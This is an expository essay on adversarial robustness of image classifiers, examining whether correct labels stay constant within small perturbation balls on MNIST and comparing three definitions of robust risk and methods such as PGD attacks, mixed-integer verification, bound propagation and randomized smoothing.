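Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be robust when images with different labels are far enough apart. If images of different digits are always at least 2r apart, an image less than r from a 3 must be more than r from every image of another digit. A classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest known digit will therefore return 3 for every image less than r from a 3. For the MNIST training images, r is 0.3685.

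But this classifier returns 3 for those images whether or not they show a 3. The proof defines success as matching the label of the original image, so it already assumes truth proximity. Yang and colleagues don't claim to have tested that assumption. They caution that their measurements concern the stored images, while the theorem concerns every image that could occur.

Suppose images have a single pixel and there are two stored examples, one at 0.1 with the label 3 and one at 0.9 with the label 5. At ε = 0.1, truth proximity holds around both examples if the correct label changes at 0.5, but fails around the first if it changes at 0.15. The stored examples, which are 0.8 apart, are equally compatible with both possibilities.

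*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into an image of a different class. Truth proximity fails as soon as ε reaches ε*(x). Turning x into the nearest stored image with a different label changes its class, so the distance to that image is an upper limit on ε*(x). Justifying truth proximity requires a lower limit, which no collection of labelled images can supply without some further assumption about the images in between.

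The actual value can be much smaller than the upper limit. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST test digits by at most 0.3 to make images that most people read as a different digit, although 0.3 is less than half the distance between the closest pair of images with different labels. They suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of the same kind might not contain such images, because MNIST's digits are all centred and cleaned up in the same way.

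The size of the gaps may also have more to do with the L∞ distance than with the digits. This distance depends only on the pixel that differs most, and two people's handwriting will nearly always differ a lot at some pixel, even when they write the same digit. The wrong labels in the MNIST test set support this. For ten test images, most of the workers Northcutt and colleagues paid chose a digit other than the stored label. Yang and colleagues used the stored labels, so for these ten images, training images of the digit the workers saw counted as a different class. Yet none of those training images was closer than 0.812 to the test image, which suggests that two images of the same digit can be as far apart as images of different digits.

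Photographs give further reason for caution. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* says that a human observer would probably not change their answer on CIFAR-10 even at the largest ε it tests. But Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of 25/255, or about 0.098, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. That is slightly less than half the distance between the closest pair in the table. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a change of 16/255 that made a photograph of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. Cats and shower curtains are both classes in ImageNet, the larger collection from which Restricted ImageNet takes its classes. A random change of the same size had no meaning to a viewer, so testing random changes would not have revealed the problem.

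### What readers make of altered digits

A more direct way to test truth proximity is to show people altered images and ask what they see. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) asked 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, whether each image they were shown was a digit and, if so, which one.

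A program made the altered images by attacking a version of LeNet. At each step, it chose two pixels whose change would raise the score of a target digit and lower the others, and by default it turned both fully black. It stopped when the network classified the image as the target digit or when it reached the limit of about 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

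Papernot and colleagues ran three experiments with people:

| Images | Participants | Recognised as a digit | Given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 unaltered digits | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels blackened | 184 (whole experiment) | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels blackened | 184 (whole experiment) | not given | 71% |
| Strength of the change varied | 203 | 96% | 95% |

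In the last experiment, the program changed each chosen pixel by different amounts. When the change was at most 0.7 in either direction, participants did about as well as on unaltered digits. When the program turned pixels fully black or white, participants gave the original label about 90% of the time.

These results show that people can read digits through a good deal of interference. They are weaker evidence for truth proximity in the ε-ball, because the ball allows different kinds of changes. An image with 50 black specks is outside the ball even at ε = 0.4, but an image with a faint second digit behind the first can be inside it.

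The averages are also hard to interpret. Participants gave the stored label for only 95.3% of ordinary MNIST digits, which people can recognise almost perfectly, so some participants probably answered carelessly. When the share of answers matching the label falls to 90%, the extra mismatches may come from images that look like another digit, from images that look like no digit, or from more carelessness.

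Truth proximity is a claim about every image in a ball, so one clear exception refutes it. Papernot and colleagues' program chose changes that would mislead a network, and most of those happened not to mislead people, but even thousands of such cases can't confirm the claim. To find exceptions, a researcher has to look for changes that mislead people, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

### The search for a better distance

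Perhaps the trouble lies with the L∞ distance, and some other distance would keep images of the same digit together. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the correct labels if it always ranks images with the same label as closer. In symbols, for any images x, x₁ and x₂:

if c(x₁) = c(x) and c(x₂) ≠ c(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

The L∞ distance isn't aligned with labels, because an image can be farther from one that shares its label than from one that doesn't. Shifting a 7 by two pixels moves some black pixels onto white background, so the shifted 7 is close to 1 away from the original, while a uniformly grey image is only 0.5 away. Straight-line distance doesn't solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of equal straight-line size to a photograph of a goldfinch. One adds random noise that a viewer can't see, and the other replaces the bird with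 a pineapple.

They then prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof needs only one labelled example of each digit. Call these examples a_0, a_1, …, a_9, and let x be a new image whose correct label is 7. The example a_7 has the same label as x, and the other nine have different labels. Because the distance is aligned,

dist(x, a_7) < dist(x, a_j) for every other digit j.

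Given an aligned distance, a program can therefore classify any handwritten digit correctly by computing the digit's distance to ten labeled examples, one of each digit, and returning the label of the nearest. This works however the writer drew the digit and whichever examples the programmer picked, and it requires no training.

Conversely, any perfect classifier f gives an aligned distance. Let the distance between two images be 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Images with the same label are then always closer than images with different labels. This distance would be useless for testing f, because it is defined by f's own labels.

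Defining an aligned distance therefore raises the same problem as defining the predicate P, the program that would decide whether a label is correct. A researcher who measures similarity to avoid defining the digit 7 will face that problem when choosing the measure.

However, alignment is a much stronger requirement than truth proximity. It requires every 7, including 7s with a crossbar and 7s in a different corner of the image, to be closer to a given 7 than any image that is not a 7. Truth proximity at ε = 0.1 only requires that a small ball around one image contain nothing but 7s, and a crude distance can meet that requirement for many images. The proof rules out having a ball around every digit that exactly fits the true region. With a crude distance, some 7s will always be outside the ball, where a robustness proof does not apply, and enlarging the ball to include them eventually includes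 other digits too.

### Images far from any labelled example

Training for robustness commonly relies on truth proximity. The procedure alters a labelled image within the ε-ball and adjusts the network until it gives the altered image the original label. It therefore provides no labels for inputs that are far from every labelled image.

This matters because such inputs can come up. A program that searches for the image with the highest score for 7 does not have to stay near any real 7, and a long search can end very far from the data. Papernot and colleagues tried something like this with a program that started from a blank image and added ink until the network returned each digit in turn. They report that a person could clearly recognise the images for 0, 2, 3 and 5 as the intended digits, but make no such claim for the other six. They also describe earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues,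 who produced images that looked like noise to people but that a network labelled with great confidence, one of them as a television.

A classifier could be robust at ε = 0.1 around all 70,000 MNIST images and still do this, because the search takes place outside the ε-balls around those images. Increasing ε would not help, since at ε = 0.5 every ball contains the grey image.

Alternatively, people could label the images that the search tries. This avoids the need for truth proximity, but a search may try millions of images, and labelling them all would be slow and expensive. People may also label these images less reliably than ordinary handwriting. A search that optimises hard enough may find images that mislead both the classifier and the people labelling them, and the labels would then be wrong on the images that matter most to the search.

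## Three meanings of robustness and how they relate to truth

Researchers use the word "robust" for three different properties of a classifier. Diochnos and colleagues separate them by asking what a researcher compares with f(x′), the prediction on a changed image x′. It could be f(x), the prediction on the original image, or c(x), the correct label of the original, or c(x′), the correct label of the changed image. Each comparison gives a risk:

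- Prediction-change risk = Pr[f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in the ε-ball around x]
- Corrupted-instance risk = Pr[f(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′ in the ε-ball around x]
- Error-region risk = Pr[f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ in the ε-ball around x]

Pr is the probability that a condition holds for an image x drawn at random, which researchers estimate by the share of test images for which the condition holds. The name "corrupted instance" comes from the idea that the classifier receives a corrupted form of x and should still recover the original label. The error region is the set of images that f labels wrongly, so error-region risk is the share of images within ε of that set.

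When ε = 0, the ball contains only x, so prediction-change risk is zero and the other two risks equal the ordinary error rate. None of the three risks can fall as ε grows.

The table shows which comparisons count a changed image as a failure.

| Example | f(x) | c(x) | f(x′) | c(x′) | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint specks on a 7 make f answer 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
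| A 4 closes into a 9 and f answers 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| A 4 closes into a 9 and f still answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | no | no | yes |
| f reads a 7 as a 1 before and after the change | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | no | yes | yes |
| f reads a 7 as a 1 but gets the changed image right | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | yes | no | no |

In the last row, the original 7 still counts toward both corrupted-instance and error-region risk, because the ball around x includes x itself, which f mislabels.

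Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls a change relevant if it alters the correct label and irrelevant if it does not. For an irrelevant change, the corrupted-instance and error-region comparisons agree because c(x) and c(x′) are the same label. If f is also right on the original image, all three comparisons agree. Diochnos and colleagues give these two conditions, truth proximity and a classifier that starts out correct, as the ones under which the definitions coincide.

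### What each risk requires

Prediction-change risk requires only the classifier, so researchers can study it on unlabelled images. Corrupted-instance risk also requires one correct label for each original image, which MNIST supplies. Papers often report robust accuracy, which is one minus this risk. Error-region risk requires the correct label of every image in every ball. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, call this definition "typically not measurable" and use the corrupted-instance one.

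*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls error-region risk "exact in the ball", because f must match the correct label everywhere in the ball, and corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball". The second name can mislead, since a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball is constant there but still fails.

Gourdeau and colleagues point out that evaluating exact-in-the-ball risk requires knowing the target function c outside the training set. A learning algorithm can get this knowledge through membership queries, in which it submits any input and receives the correct label. For MNIST, people would have to label altered images one at a time, and they could never label every image in a ball. A verifier can check f over the whole ball by analysing the network's weights, but this method doesn't work for c, which has no weights.

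*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) considers a more powerful kind of help, an oracle that takes a classifier f and a region around a training example, and either confirms that f and c agree throughout the region or returns an input on which they differ. This would settle whether f is right everywhere around a given digit, but building such an oracle for digits would require the missing definition of the correct label. Gourdeau also proves that if the oracle's region is smaller than the ball in which the classifier must be right, then for many kinds of function, even with this oracle, no algorithm can learn robustly without some assumption about how the data are distributed.

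Researchers disagree about which risk to use. Liu works mainly with corrupted-instance risk because the true class is usually unknown outside the training set, and warns that papers that confuse the definitions can falsely appear to contradict each other. Diochnos and colleagues use error-region risk by default. They separate what a risk means from how researchers estimate it, and accept that the other two risks may serve as approximations when c(x′) is unknown. Their approach seems better for describing MNIST experiments, because people want a digit classifier to be right about the image it is given. Corrupted-instance risk estimates how often the classifier fails at this, and the estimate is accurate only to the extent that truth proximity holds.

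### A constant classifier and a perfect one

A classifier that answers 3 for every image has zero prediction-change risk at every ε, and a verifier could prove it locally robust around all 10,000 test images. Its accuracy is about 10%, because about a tenth of the digits are 3s. Its corrupted-instance risk is therefore about 90% at every ε. Its error-region risk is at least that high, and is higher if any of the 3s lies within ε of an image of another digit.

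Wang and colleagues criticize the prediction-change definition because a network can satisfy it by always making the same wrong prediction. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, instead postulate that any proper measure of robustness should give a constant classifier the highest possible score, because they see robustness and accuracy as separate goals. Either position is workable, but under the second, a high robustness score is no evidence that the predicted labels are right.

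Suppose f is perfect, so f(x) = c(x) for every image. Its error-region risk is zero at every ε because it has no error region. But its answer must change wherever the correct label changes, so its prediction-change risk and corrupted-instance risk both equal the share of images around which truth proximity fails. If that share were 5%, a perfect classifier would have a robust accuracy of 95%, and a researcher who knew only this figure might try to improve the classifier.

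Sometimes no classifier can reach zero corrupted-instance risk. At ε = 0.4, the balls around the closest pair of differently labelled MNIST training images overlap, and any label a classifier gives an image in the overlap is wrong for at least one of the pair. Gourdeau and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the balls around the data overlap to form one connected region. A classifier with zero corrupted-instance risk would then have to give the same label throughout the region, so it can exist only if all the data have the same correct label.

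### Parity and other unstable functions

Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. study strings of bits instead of images and measure a change by the number of bits flipped. The right answer in these problems is defined exactly, so all three risks can be calculated.

A parity function depends on certain relevant bits in a string. It returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the relevant bits are the first three and a string begins with 101. Two of the three bits are 1, so the function returns 0. Flipping any one of them gives 001, 111 or 100, all of which have an odd number of 1s, so the output becomes 1. Flipping one relevant bit changes the output for every other string too, because the number of 1s among the relevant bits always changes from odd to even or from even to odd.

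The correct function therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, the worst possible value, even if only one flip is allowed. Its prediction-change risk is also 1, while its error-region risk is 0. A classifier that always answers 0 is right for half of all strings, and Gourdeau notes that its corrupted-instance risk is 1/2 when all strings are equally likely. A training procedure that minimised corrupted-instance risk would select this constant classifier over the correct function.

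Parity is an extreme example, but Gourdeau proves a similar result for functions that output "yes" when certain bits are all 1. With three such bits and one flip allowed, the correct function has a corrupted-instance risk of 50%, the share of strings around which truth proximity fails. A classifier that always outputs "no" has a risk of 12.5%, because the correct output is "yes" for one string in eight.

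Corrupted-instance risk can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when two particular bits are both 1, but a classifier has learned to say "yes" only when those two and 18 others are all 1. A formula that Diochnos and colleagues derive gives an average of about ten flips before the classifier changes its answer on a random string. Yet at most three flips are enough to reach a string that it gets wrong. Usually it is enough to set the two bits that matter to 1, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the classifier still says "no". Diochnos and colleagues report that FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, often produces classifiers that, like this one, require too many conditions, and they cite such gaps as a reason to prefer the error-region definition.

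Handwritten digits are far more stable than parity, so these results don't show how large the differences are on MNIST. Gourdeau suggests that MNIST may still be a difficult case, because someone could easily turn a 3 into an 8 and some digits could be either a 1 or a 7, whereas boats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are well separated. Yang and colleagues measured wider L∞ gaps for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, but Gourdeau is considering how few strokes it takes to make a different digit.

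### A trade-off that depends on the definition

The choice of definition affects a well-known claim that classifiers must give up some accuracy to become robust. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the trade-off with an example that amounts to images of a single pixel. The example divides the range from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, with the correct label alternating between negative and positive. Every pixel value is then within ε of a value with the opposite label.

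| Classifier | Ordinary error | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues report the ordinary error and the corrupted-instance risk, which they call robust error. Each classifier is better on one of these two measures. The error-region figures follow from the definition, because the perfect classifier makes no mistakes and the constant classifier makes one within ε of every pixel value. There is no trade-off between ordinary error and error-region risk, since the perfect classifier is better on both.

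Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) make this objection in general terms in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They argue that the usual definition wrongly penalises a classifier for changing its answer when the true label changes, and support this with altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from earlier work by Sharif and colleagues. Their own definition counts a changed image against f only if f was right about the original, the correct label has stayed the same, and f is now wrong. In the first table, only the 7 with faint specks meets these conditions.

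Suggala and colleagues prove that under this definition, a classifier with the lowest achievable ordinary error also minimises any weighted sum of ordinary error and adversarial risk. The trade-off therefore disappears in principle, but the proof considers all possible classifiers, and a particular kind of network may still face it. This definition is harder to apply than the one it replaces because a researcher must know c(x′) to tell whether a changed image has kept its label. The same requirement makes error-region risk impossible to measure on digits.

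### An inequality linking the risks

Error-region risk can still be bounded by adding up three simpler quantities. Consider one image x and suppose that three things are true:

1. f is right at x, so f(x) = c(x).
2. f is constant on the ball, so f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in it.
3. c is constant on the ball, so c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in it. This is truth proximity.

Then for every x′ in the ball,

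f(x′) = f(x) = c(x) = c(x′),

and f is right throughout. If f is wrong anywhere in the ball, at least one of the three conditions must fail. The share of images with a mistake nearby therefore can't exceed the sum of the shares for which each condition fails:

error-region risk ≤ ordinary error + prediction-change risk + share of images where truth proximity fails

In a hypothetical example, a classifier gets 2% of test images wrong, and 10% of the images have a counterexample in their ball. If truth proximity holds around every image, the error-region risk is at most 2% + 10% + 0% = 12%. If truth proximity fails around 30% of the images, the limit rises to 2% + 10% + 30% = 42%, even though the classifier and its measured results are the same.

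Tibo and colleagues prove a version for random changes, which they call "trivial but noteworthy". A classifier's accuracy on the changed data is at least its accuracy on the original data, minus the probability that a random change alters the classifier's prediction and minus the probability that it alters the correct label. Using the same invented percentages for these quantities gives a lower limit of 98% − 10% − 30% = 58%. The accuracy being bounded is an average over random changes, whereas error-region risk counts an image if any image in its ball is misclassified.

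The three percentages also give a lower limit. If f is constant on a ball and c isn't, they must disagree somewhere in it, and the same is true if c is constant and f isn't. The error-region risk is therefore at least the difference between the prediction-change risk and the share of images where truth proximity fails. It is also at least the ordinary error. For the invented classifier, with 2% ordinary error and 10% prediction-change risk, the limits are:

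| Truth proximity fails for | Lowest possible error-region risk | Highest possible error-region risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of images | 10% | 12% |
| 10% of images | 2% | 22% |
| 30% of images | 20% | 42% |

The middle row has the widest range relative to its size. At the low end, f changes its answer around exactly the images where the correct label changes, and it follows the correct label each time, so its only mistakes are the original 2%. At the high end, every change in f's answer is a mistake, and f also misses every change in the correct label.

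The upper limit on error-region risk can be very loose. For parity with one flip, the correct function has no ordinary error, a prediction-change risk of 100% and a truth-proximity failure rate of 100%. These add up to an uninformative limit of 200%, while the actual error-region risk is zero. The inequality is useful only when all three quantities are small.

### Two measured terms and one assumption

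Researchers measure ordinary error with the stored labels, one per test image. They measure or bound prediction-change risk without labels, by searching each ball for counterexamples or proving that there are none. These two quantities nearly determine corrupted-instance risk, because an image counts towards it exactly when f is wrong at x or its output changes somewhere in the ball. For the invented classifier, corrupted-instance risk ranges from 10%, if every misclassified image also has a counterexample, to 12%, if no image has both problems.

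Zhang and colleagues avoid the double counting by writing corrupted-instance risk as ordinary error plus "boundary error", the share of images that f gets right but that have a counterexample nearby. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) likewise divides the failures into images in the error region and those in the "margin area", where f changes its answer within the ball. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) defines a similar "margin loss", which uses no labels because it depends only on whether f gives two different answers near x.

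This division is useful in training. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove that corrupted-instance risk on new data is at most the sum of a stability term and an accuracy term. The stability term is prediction-change risk, which training can reduce using unlabelled images. The accuracy term is the error on the labelled training images plus an allowance for the limited sample size and the flexibility of the classifier. They report that networks trained on labelled and unlabelled images together had better robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than networks trained on the labelled images alone. The unlabelled images can make f more stable, but they provide no evidence about whether c is stable.

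The remaining term, the share of images where truth proximity fails, is the prediction-change risk of the correct labelling itself. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) defines the share of inputs near which a classifier changes its answer, applies the same formula to the true labelling, and assumes that the result is below some small number μ. Its accuracy guarantees include μ, so a reader can see how much they weaken if the assumption is partly wrong.

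Most work on robustness sets this term to zero. Tibo and colleagues observe that the standard assumptions mean the changes never alter the correct label. Ashtiani and colleagues describe choosing a ball as a way for the user to encode a belief that all the points in it share a label. Suggala and colleagues state the assumption explicitly as a "margin condition", under which the probability of a label change nearby is zero, and show that their results for the usual definition can fail without it.

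Chowdhury and Urner show that even a small overestimate of the safe distance can do substantial harm. They define the margin rate of a dataset's source as the share of inputs for which the most accurate possible classifier changes its answer within a distance r. This share falls to zero as r shrinks, so a small enough r is safe for nearly all inputs. But they construct a case with clearly separated classes in which choosing r only slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs.

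For digits, the best evidence about the third term comes from showing altered images to people. These tests can put a lower limit on the term but cannot show that it is zero. The altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues made show that it is above zero at ε = 0.3.

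## How robustness is measured on MNIST

Researchers measure prediction-change risk with attacks, which search each ε-ball for a counterexample, and with verifiers, which try to prove that none exists. An attack can miss a counterexample, so counting every image on which it fails as robust can overstate robustness. Counting only the images with a proof can understate robustness, because a verifier's method may be too imprecise to find a proof for every robust image. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai et al., 2024) therefore treats attacks as giving upper bounds on robustness and formal verification as giving lower bounds.

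Both methods work with margins. If f labels an image 7, its margin over 1 is the score for 7 minus the score for 1. There are nine margins, one for each other digit. A counterexample is an image in the ball where at least one margin is negative. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* takes the label f gives the original image, picks another label, and looks for the change within ε that raises the other label's score furthest above the first label's.

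### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the margin, a list of 784 slopes, one per pixel, that gives the rate at which the margin rises or falls as that pixel gets darker. The attack works as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random image in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the margin.
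4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. If it is below 0 or above 1, move it to 0 or 1. This is the projection.
5. Run f on the new image. If the label has changed, stop, because this is a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2.

After a set number of steps without success, the attack restarts from another random image. The fast attack that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 takes a single step of size ε. Many small steps work better because the slopes change whenever a ReLU switches on or off. For one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the designers took 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points to remove images with easily found counterexamples.

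PGD can still fail, because it goes downhill to a low point that may not be the lowest in the ball. Measured robustness can therefore depend heavily on the choice of attack. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues ran three attacks on a version of LeNet with 99.08% accuracy, allowing each pixel to change by up to 20 of the 255 grey levels (ε of about 0.078). The fast attack found a counterexample for one of the 10,000 test images, the slower method of Szegedy and colleagues for 1.32% of them, and a new method for 7.15%.

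The new method keeps every ReLU on or off, as it is at the original image. The network is then linear, so linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the nearest image that gets the second-ranked label. The method misses any counterexample that switches a ReLU or gets a different label, so even 7.15% is a lower limit.

Bastani and colleagues also warn against judging a defence by the attack used to build it. After two rounds of training on counterexamples from the older method, the rate at which that method found counterexamples fell from 1.32% to 0.99%. The new method's rate hardly fell and was still 6.97%, so the network had mostly learned to resist the older method's way of searching.

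### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a classifier with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, two hidden ReLUs and two possible labels, A and B:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- margin = 2h₁ − h₂

The classifier outputs A if the margin is positive and B if it is negative. For the input (0.6, 0.2), h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0.3, so the margin is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the output is A.

At ε = 0.1, x₁ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The simplest verification method, interval arithmetic, passes these ranges through the network one operation at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.6, and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is between 0.1 and 0.5. Neither can be negative, so h₁ and h₂ keep these ranges. The margin is then at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Since this range includes negative numbers, the result is inconclusive.

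The lower end of the range is too pessimistic because it combines h₁ = 0.2 with h₂ = 0.5, but the first requires x₁ to be 0.5 and the second requires it to be 0.7. Interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both units depend on the same pixels.

A more careful calculation keeps the pixels in the formula. Both ReLUs stay on throughout the ball, so each simply passes its input along:

margin = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5

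The margin is smallest when x₁ is as low as possible and x₂ is as high as possible, at (0.5, 0.3), where it equals 0.1. It is therefore positive everywhere in the ball, so the classifier is robust at this input.

The lowest margin falls by 4 for each unit of ε, because x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 3. It equals 0.5 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.125. The lower bound from interval arithmetic falls by 6 per unit, so it can prove robustness only up to about ε = 0.083.

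At ε = 0.15 there is a counterexample at (0.45, 0.35), where h₁ is 0.1, h₂ is 0.3 and the margin is −0.1. PGD with steps of 0.05 finds it in three steps. The margin's slopes are 1 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, so each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂, and the margin goes from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. Counterexamples fill only about 1.9% of this ball, so a random test of twenty points would miss them all about two times in three.

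These calculations started from the classifier's own answer, A, and did not use the correct label, so they would be the same if the correct label were B.

### Mixed-integer programming

The calculation was easy because both ReLUs stayed on. For the input (0.36, 0.14) at ε = 0.1, the first unit stays on, but the input to the second, z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. The second unit is therefore on for some inputs in the ball and off for others, so no single linear formula gives the network's output over the whole ball.

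A mixed-integer program handles this with a switch, a, that must be either 0 or 1. Tjeng and colleagues describe a ReLU with output y and input z between l and u by four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires that z is not positive. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires that z is not negative. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

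A solver can now minimise the margin. With the switch at 0, the second unit contributes nothing and the margin is 2(x₁ − x₂). With the switch at 1, the margin is x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. The margin is at least 0.04 in both cases, so the classifier is robust at this input too.

In a larger network, the main task is to leave as few ReLUs undecided as possible. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the range of each ReLU's input with interval arithmetic, and use slower linear programming only for units whose range still includes zero. They also drop any digit whose score can't be the highest anywhere in the ball. For the network on which they settled all 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1, this removed between six and seven digits per image on average. Preparing the problem took 3.4 seconds per image and solving it took 0.08 seconds. When they computed the ranges for all possible images instead of only those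 in the ball, the average total rose from 3.5 seconds to 58 seconds.

They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the other 95.62% have none. They did the same for networks with the same architecture trained for larger values of ε. The table below gives the results as shares of the test set, alongside results from PGD and from an earlier verifier that could not always decide whether an image had an adversarial example.

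| ε | Ordinary accuracy | PGD finds nothing | Exact robust accuracy | Proved by the earlier verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

PGD overestimates robust accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and by almost 10 at ε = 0.4. The earlier verifier underestimates it by 1.4 points at ε = 0.1 and by 13.5 at ε = 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is most likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one is almost ε away, because very little of the ball then contains counterexamples.

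The earlier verifier did fairly well here because the training procedure had optimised these networks for it. On small networks without such training, the best lower bounds from incomplete verifiers were less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. For a network that was robust at 0.1, these verifiers could prove robustness only below 0.05.

### Bound propagation with branching

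Bound propagation is faster than solving a full mixed-integer program. It replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines that enclose its possible outputs. In the example, z runs from −0.2 to 0.2 and y from 0 to 0.2, so y is never above the line 0.5z + 0.1. The margin is therefore never below

2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.1 = 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 0.15.

The minimum of this expression over the ball is −0.06, at (0.26, 0.24). The true minimum is 0.04, so the straight line made the bound too loose, and the result is inconclusive.

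The verifier then branches, splitting the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU off and one with it on. Each case has an exact linear formula, and the margin is at least 0.04 in both. In a large network, the verifier splits one ReLU at a time, recomputes the bounds and drops every case in which all the margins are positive. It usually has to split only a small fraction of the possible on/off combinations.

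α,β-CROWN is the best-known program of this kind. The α stands for slopes that it can adjust. When an undecided ReLU needs a lower limit, any line y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the program searches for the slopes that give the tightest overall bound. The β stands for extra variables that carry the on-or-off assumptions of each case into the bounds. A graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

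Albarghouthi distinguishes constraint-based methods, which are complete, from abstraction-based methods, which are approximate. A verifier that only bounds each ReLU with straight lines is approximate. If it also branches, splitting ReLUs into their active and inactive cases, it can determine whether the network is robust on every image, given enough time.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's weights by building a new classifier, g, out of f. To label an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose f returns 7 on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half. Then g provably returns 7 for every image within the straight-line distance

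R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of the bell curve lies. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. This works because moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the two clouds overlap, so the votes can't change much.

Researchers can apply the method to networks too large for other verifiers, since it only requires running f. However, the guarantee covers g, not f, and each image takes many runs. Researchers also have to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

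A further difficulty on MNIST is that changing all 784 pixels by ε moves the image a straight-line distance of √784 × ε, or 28ε. A radius of 0.58 therefore guarantees robustness only for ε up to about 0.02. To cover ε = 0.1, the radius must be 2.8, which for p = 0.99 requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. That is more than the whole range from white to black, and f could hardly classify digits with so much noise.

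### Robust accuracy, frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues define three measures of robustness that don't use correct labels. The pointwise robustness of f at an image is the smallest ε at which f stops being robust there. For the two-pixel network, it is 0.125 at (0.6, 0.2) and 0.11 at (0.36, 0.14). The adversarial frequency is the share of images whose pointwise robustness is at most ε. This equals the prediction-change risk, except for exact ties. The adversarial severity is the average pointwise robustness of those images, so a lower severity is worse.

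Suppose four images have pointwise robustness values of 0.04, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.125. At ε = 0.1, only the first two values are below the threshold, so the frequency is 50% and the severity, which is the average of those two values, is 0.06.

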